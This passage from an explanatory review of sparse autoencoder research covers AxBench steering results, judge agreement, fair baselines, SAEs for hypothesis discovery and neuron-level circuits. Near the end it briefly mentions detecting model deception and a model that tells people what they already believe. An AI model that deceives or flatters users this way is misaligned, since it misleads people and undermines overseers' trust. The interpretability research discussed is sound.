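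*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a similar check by AxBench's creators. Five people each graded 30 steered answers from six methods. Grades from the judge, GPT-4o mini, had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between one person and another. GPT-4o mini was thus about as good a judge as another person would have been, but people did not agree very closely. Random disagreement should largely average out, but a bias against one method would not. Thirty answers per person, or about five per method if evenly divided, are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

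The vagueness of the concepts may be partly to blame. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between people and a language model judge on 432 concept grades from a different benchmark. The correlation was 0.95 for the most specific concepts and about 0.83 for the broader ones. AxBench's concepts include "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and it is hard to say what an answer must contain to express that.

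Wu and colleagues also did not release the instructions they had sampled, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Scores seem fairly stable within their own setup. When they changed how they calculated a feature's maximum activation, which sets the scale for steering, the average SAE score moved only from 0.165 to 0.152. Scores differ much more between studies that also changed the judge, the instructions or the arithmetic. A ranking from a single study is therefore safer to trust than a comparison between a new SAE score and an old score for DiffMean or LoRA, which is the kind of comparison that both Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen make.

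### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting matters for practical use, but think it can seem an unfair baseline because the model was trained to follow instructions. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model. AxBench's prompts were also stronger than plain requests, since GPT-4o mini wrote a detailed prompt for each concept and could include examples of the desired behaviour.

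Whether it is unfair to compare SAEs with prompting depends on what the test is for. A developer who wants a chatbot to talk about baseball has no reason to ignore prompting, the easiest method, just because the model was trained to respond well to it. But prompting is a poor comparison for testing whether SAEs have found the directions that a model uses to represent concepts, since prompting doesn't involve finding a direction.

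DiffMean is a better comparison for that purpose. It gains no advantage from the model's training to follow instructions, and it still beat the SAE, so the complaint about prompting can't fully explain the SAE's poor result. But DiffMean won less decisively than prompting, with a win rate against the SAE of 58.7% across concepts, compared with 94.5% for prompting, counting each tie as half a win.

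A fairer test would choose SAE features by their effect on the output, then compare them with DiffMean on the same concepts, using the same judge. Arad and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all tested only SAE features, or SAE features and prompting, on their chosen concepts. DiffMean's lead over SAEs was small, so better features might close it. Prompting's lead is much larger, and none of the three papers closes it.

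### The reply from AxBench's creators

Aryaman Arora responded to the rebuttal with a joke on Twitter, asking "has anyone ever written a diss track of your paper". Christopher Potts of Stanford replied with a song, posted on June 9, 2026. Its first verse mocks SAEs, and its second mocks the causal methods Potts works on.

In his notes to the song, Potts defends benchmarks like AxBench but doesn't discuss the new labels or the claim about steering strengths. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Potts has some sympathy for this, but thinks that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while outsiders struggle to get any. The AxBench team built its benchmark "on a shoestring budget in just a few months", and Potts suggests that Anthropic could afford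 to make a new version every week. If a benchmark is flawed or out of date, researchers can replace it.

The costs support this argument. Potts estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost more than $200,000 in computing, whereas Arad and colleagues paid $65 to have a language model grade their AxBench answers. Wu and colleagues had themselves suggested testing SAEs again when better labels became available.

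## Do the negative results matter if sparse autoencoders are for discovery?

AxBench gives every method a concept to detect or steer towards. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified yet. If they are right, AxBench's results could be correct and still have little bearing on the best use of SAEs.

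### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Someone who wants to detect texts about dogs, make a model less sycophantic or remove its knowledge of bioweapons has to name the concept first. SAEs did worse than simpler methods on tasks of this kind. For someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline, the concept is the output. That concept may already be familiar. A researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

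Wu and colleagues acknowledged in the AxBench paper that their supervised methods need concepts known in advance. DiffMean, for instance, needs texts already labeled by whether they contain the concept. An SAE learns from unlabeled text, and its dictionary provides thousands of candidate concepts at once.

According to Peng and colleagues, errors also do less harm in discovery. Suppose a feature is active on only half of the headlines that express surprise. It is a poor detector, but it can still give a researcher the idea that surprise matters for clicks. A language model can then mark every headline that expresses surprise, and the researcher can compare clicks on those headlines with clicks on the others, without using the SAE again. If the idea was wrong, the comparison will show it.

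This check catches false leads but not omissions, because a concept that no feature represents never becomes a hypothesis. A useful feature with the wrong label can also lead a researcher to test and reject the wrong idea. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. The poor labels that hurt SAEs on AxBench are therefore a problem for discovery too, unless researchers write better ones.

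The June 2025 preprint had a blunter title, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". The published title drops the second half, and Peng and colleagues now say that SAEs may become useful for known concepts too, citing Arad and colleagues' work on steering.

Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar distinction. In the March 2025 exchange with Marks, Nanda said people had hoped SAEs would both reveal unknown concepts and break activations down crisply and completely. DeepMind had tested the second hope. Nanda still thought the first was promising but considered it a weaker claim.

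### Finding hypotheses in text

The position paper's main example is a method by the same five authors, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025). The method starts with texts that each have an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings. It trains a small SAE, with roughly a thousand features, on the texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. A regression then selects the 20 features that together best predict the outcome. For each of these features, GPT-4o compares texts on which the feature is strongly and weakly active, and writes a description that serves as a hypothesis.

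They also prove how much a hypothesis can lose when its description doesn't quite match the feature. For an outcome between 0 and 1,

S(concept) ≥ S(feature) − δ

Here S(feature) is the size of the difference in average outcome between texts on which the feature is active and all other texts. S(concept) is the same difference between texts with and without the described concept. The penalty δ is

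δ = (1 − m) / q

where m measures how well the description fits. It is the lower of two shares: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The divisor q is the share of texts without the concept or the share on which the feature is inactive, whichever is lower. Suppose a feature goes with a difference of 0.20, m is 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 90% of texts. Then δ is about 0.11, and the concept must go with a difference of at least 0.09. If m falls to 0.8, δ exceeds 0.20 and the guarantee disappears, although the concept may still predict the outcome.

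Movva and colleagues tested whether the method could find concepts that predict which of two headlines for the same article drew more clicks, the star rating of a Yelp restaurant review, and the party of a speaker in the US Congress. GPT-4o mini marked which held-out texts contained each concept, and the researchers counted how many of the 20 hypotheses still predicted the outcome when all were in the same regression. They compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, then has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses directly from labelled examples.

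| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The SAE's lead is largest on headlines. BERTopic probably did so badly there because two headlines for the same article have nearly the same topic. On reviews the lead is small, and HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted the ratings slightly better overall. But some of them, such as disappointment with the dining experience, nearly restated the rating. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because it used GPT-4o mini to propose hypotheses, while the SAE method used the larger GPT-4o to describe features.

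The method also added to what researchers already knew about these datasets. An earlier study had listed phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat, and counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from a larger run of the SAE method raised this to 0.74. For example, researchers could tell from the older list that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, and the SAE method added the hypothesis that Democrats were criticising those companies.

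This is better evidence for SAEs than most of the steering results, because Movva and colleagues ran the competing methods on the same data. But their SAE takes text embeddings as input, so its success doesn't show that SAEs can reveal how a language model works.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE on a language model's activations, though they also study texts rather than the model. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest value of each of about 65,000 features. These values work like a very long list of tags for the text. Nanda and Lewis Smith, who both signed the DeepMind post, are co-authors.

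In one test, Jiang and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same prompts. The features suggested, for example, that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, and a language model judge confirmed a difference of 20 percentage points. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two methods that used only language models, and they cost between an eighth and a half as much to produce. In another test, the researchers hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them in only some of ten shuffled versions of the data.

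Their most convincing case concerns Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the answers. The cause was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appeared in answers to mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that the model had learned to use the phrase, most often on problems with several parts and a named character, and even on some coding questions. The language model they used for comparison had missed the pattern. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, for most such comparisons, so a stronger model might have found it.

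Other researchers have adopted the approach. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies it to economics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts Movva and colleagues' method so that researchers can account for other variables when they select features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to look for the cues that distinguish AI-written text.

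### Can simpler tools make the same discoveries?

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind made a discovery of this kind during their harmful-intent experiment. They looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and one feature seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, so the team removed the difference. They doubted they would have noticed it using linear probes alone, unless they had read the data themselves.

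However, they conceded that simpler tools might have worked, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar flaw both with an SAE and without one. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

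This doesn't fit the position paper's division. Peng and colleagues say that Kantamneni and colleagues tested only known concepts, but the flaw in this part of the study was not known in advance, and a simple classifier was enough to reveal it. However, the researchers had already found the flaw with the SAE, so they knew what to look for when they examined the classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show that they would have noticed the flaw without the SAE.

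They found another problem in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled for grammatical correctness. One SAE feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences that CoLA listed as correct. Logistic regression flagged similar sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabeled sentences, the SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression had learned from wrong labels.

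Kantamneni and colleagues also name two remaining advantages of SAEs. Websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of SAE features, and an SAE can reveal several separate patterns where a classifier gives only one direction. Marks adds that inspecting a classifier to see what it has learned is arguably interpretability too. If so, the punctuation result weakens the case for SAEs without weakening the case for interpretability research in general.

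### Discovery inside a model

Peng and colleagues' other main example does concern a model's own workings. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a carrot, ends in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it began that line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues report that further intervention experiments on the model confirmed this.

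The concepts to test would have been hard to guess beforehand, so this is a good example of discovery. But Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders, a related sparse method. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder uses activations from one part of a model to predict those in a later part. The result therefore supports the wider family of methods more than it supports the SAEs in AxBench.

It also leaves open whether the model's own neurons would have been enough. Potts, one of AxBench's authors, suspects they often are. A language model's feed-forward layers expand each token's activations into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, and then compress the list again. In most recent models, gates in these layers help control how active each neuron is. Potts thinks this makes the layers resemble SAEs and reduces the need for a separate SAE, though he acknowledges that this may be just his opinion.

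Potts cites *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which was led by the same two researchers as AxBench. They tested how few neurons or SAE features Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". They kept the most influential ones, replaced the rest with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of it, which is similar to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier studies had used the layer's output after compression, which needs roughly 100 times as many units.

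Arora and colleagues repeated another of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found groups of neurons for Texas and for saying a capital, among others. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

This shows that transcoders aren't necessary for every such discovery. However, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons by hand from 257 influential ones, and already knew what Anthropic had found. Their results don't show that each neuron stands for one concept, or that someone without Anthropic's results would have recognised the same steps. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

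### Potts's objections to free discovery

Potts also doubts that SAEs explore as freely as their supporters suggest. An SAE has a fixed number of features, while the number of possible concepts is probably infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably picks out the most important ones. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, the model may lack the concept too, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. To find out with SAEs, researchers have to change the setup and train again.

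This is a strong objection to using an SAE as an inventory of everything a model represents. A safety researcher who finds no feature for deception doesn't have good evidence that the model can't deceive. The objection matters less to someone who wants a few new ideas about headlines, because an incomplete dictionary can still provide them.

Potts's second point is that using sparse autoencoders involves some supervision in practice. Researchers expect certain features, and if these don't appear, they adjust the setup and try again. They may also choose training data that suits the task. This weakens the contrast with supervised methods but doesn't remove it, since choosing congressional speeches as training data is still very different from labelling every speech that criticises oil companies.

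The third objection is cost. Potts estimates that Gemma Scope cost more than $200,000, excluding the cost of running the Gemma models and storing their activations. He argues that training thousands of small supervised models is often cheaper than training one large SAE. But Gemma Scope contains hundreds of SAEs, so a typical one cost far less than the total, and others can reuse them for free. Discovery in text can be even cheaper. Movva and colleagues analysed the congressional speeches in 18 minutes, including training the SAE on one graphics card, and paid $1.29 for language models. HypoGeniC cost $11.02 and NLParam $69.92, although both used far fewer speeches. BERTopic was cheapest at $0.19.

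### Known concepts without labelled data

Marks separately argues that interpretability can be useful even when the concept of interest is already known. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He sees more value in situations where people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it.

His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man, the labels can't separate gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can read the descriptions of the features that the classifier uses and switch off those about gender. DiffMean or a probe would need examples of male nurses or female professors.

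AxBench doesn't test this case, because it supplies the supervised methods with labelled texts for every concept. But a language model wrote those texts, which suggests that labelled data is easy to get for many concepts that people can name. Similarly, one reader told Marks that the problem probably wouldn't arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. A simple method that deletes gendered words also worked well on the biographies. Marks accepts that this makes the task less impressive and makes him less confident that the SAE method would work on harder tasks.

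His harder example is distinguishing a model that tells people what it believes from one that tells them what they already believe. The two models give the same answer whenever the person is right, and when nobody knows the right answer, it is hard to label examples that would tell the models apart.
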